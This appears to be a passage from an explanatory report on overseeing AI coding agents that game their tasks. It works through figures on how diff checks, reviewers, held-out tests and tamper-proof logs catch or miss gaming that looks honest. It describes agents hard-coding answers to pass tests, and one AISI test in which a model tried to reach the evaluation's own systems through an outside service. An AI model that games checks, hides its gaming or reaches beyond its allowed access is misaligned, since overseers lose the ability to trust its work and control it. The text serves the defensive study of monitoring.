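Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Alarm counts would then be misleading. Suppose agents game 400 of 10,000 changes, and a tenth of the gamed changes look honest. A diff check that did as well as the limit allows, with a 5% false positive rate, would catch 362 and miss 38. If later agents gamed only 100 changes but 40% of those looked honest, the check would catch 62 and miss 38. Correct alarms would fall by more than four-fifths, but the number of missed changes would stay the same.

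### How far better checking can help

Refuting a change often takes much less work than writing it, because one counterexample is enough. A program can compare the parser that hard-codes 29 February 2024 with Python's calendar on all 36,525 dates from 2000 to 2099. It would find 24 failures, one for each leap day except the one in 2024. If the overseer generates new tests each time, training against them should also push an agent towards correct code. Refuting a change saves less work when the program is large and has no reference version. Tests also can't expose the agent that copied the correct leap-year rule, because its code gives the right answers.

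Reviewers will also improve as models do. With *q* at 0.4 and 5% false positives, raising a reviewer's catch rate for visible gaming from 80% to 99% would raise its overall catch rate from 50% to about 61%. That gain is worthwhile, but even catching all visible gaming would only bring the overall rate to 62%. The models writing the code will improve too, and OpenAI's reviewer already found a smaller share of known problems in Codex's code than in human code. Jarmak notes that using judges from different model families removes one source of shared errors but doesn't make the judges independent, since they may have learned from the same public material or may all lack the same information.

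The most useful response is to keep tests and logs out of the agent's reach. Held-out tests can catch bad code that looks normal to a reviewer, as in SpecBench, but they give identical diffs the same result because they depend only on the code. A log kept by another system can separate identical diffs because it records what each agent did.

Logs also hold up better when developers train against them. If a penalty depends on a complete record of downloads, the agent can avoid it only by not downloading the answer, which is what the developer wanted. To be complete, the record has to cover every route the agent could use to get the answer. In one of AISI's tests, a model facing an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's own systems, and a security alert exposed the attempt.

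Most of the misconduct found so far is careless. Agents hard-code answers in plain view and often admit it in their reports. Jordan Taylor, first author on both AISI reports, wrote in a personal comment that overseers can usually catch AIs that deliberately misbehave, for example by reading their reasoning or because the AIs admit it. If *q* is small today, diff checks can catch most gaming. But Taylor suggested that current oversight may be on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming, and training against visible signs would remove the careless cases first.

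Known cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 60 of 100 gamed changes are careless and 40 look honest. If a diff check catches all 60 careless ones and 2 of the others by luck, 97% of the known cases will be careless. Any overseer who learned about misconduct mainly from diffs would see a similarly biased sample. A random audit using logs the agent could not edit would give a less biased one.
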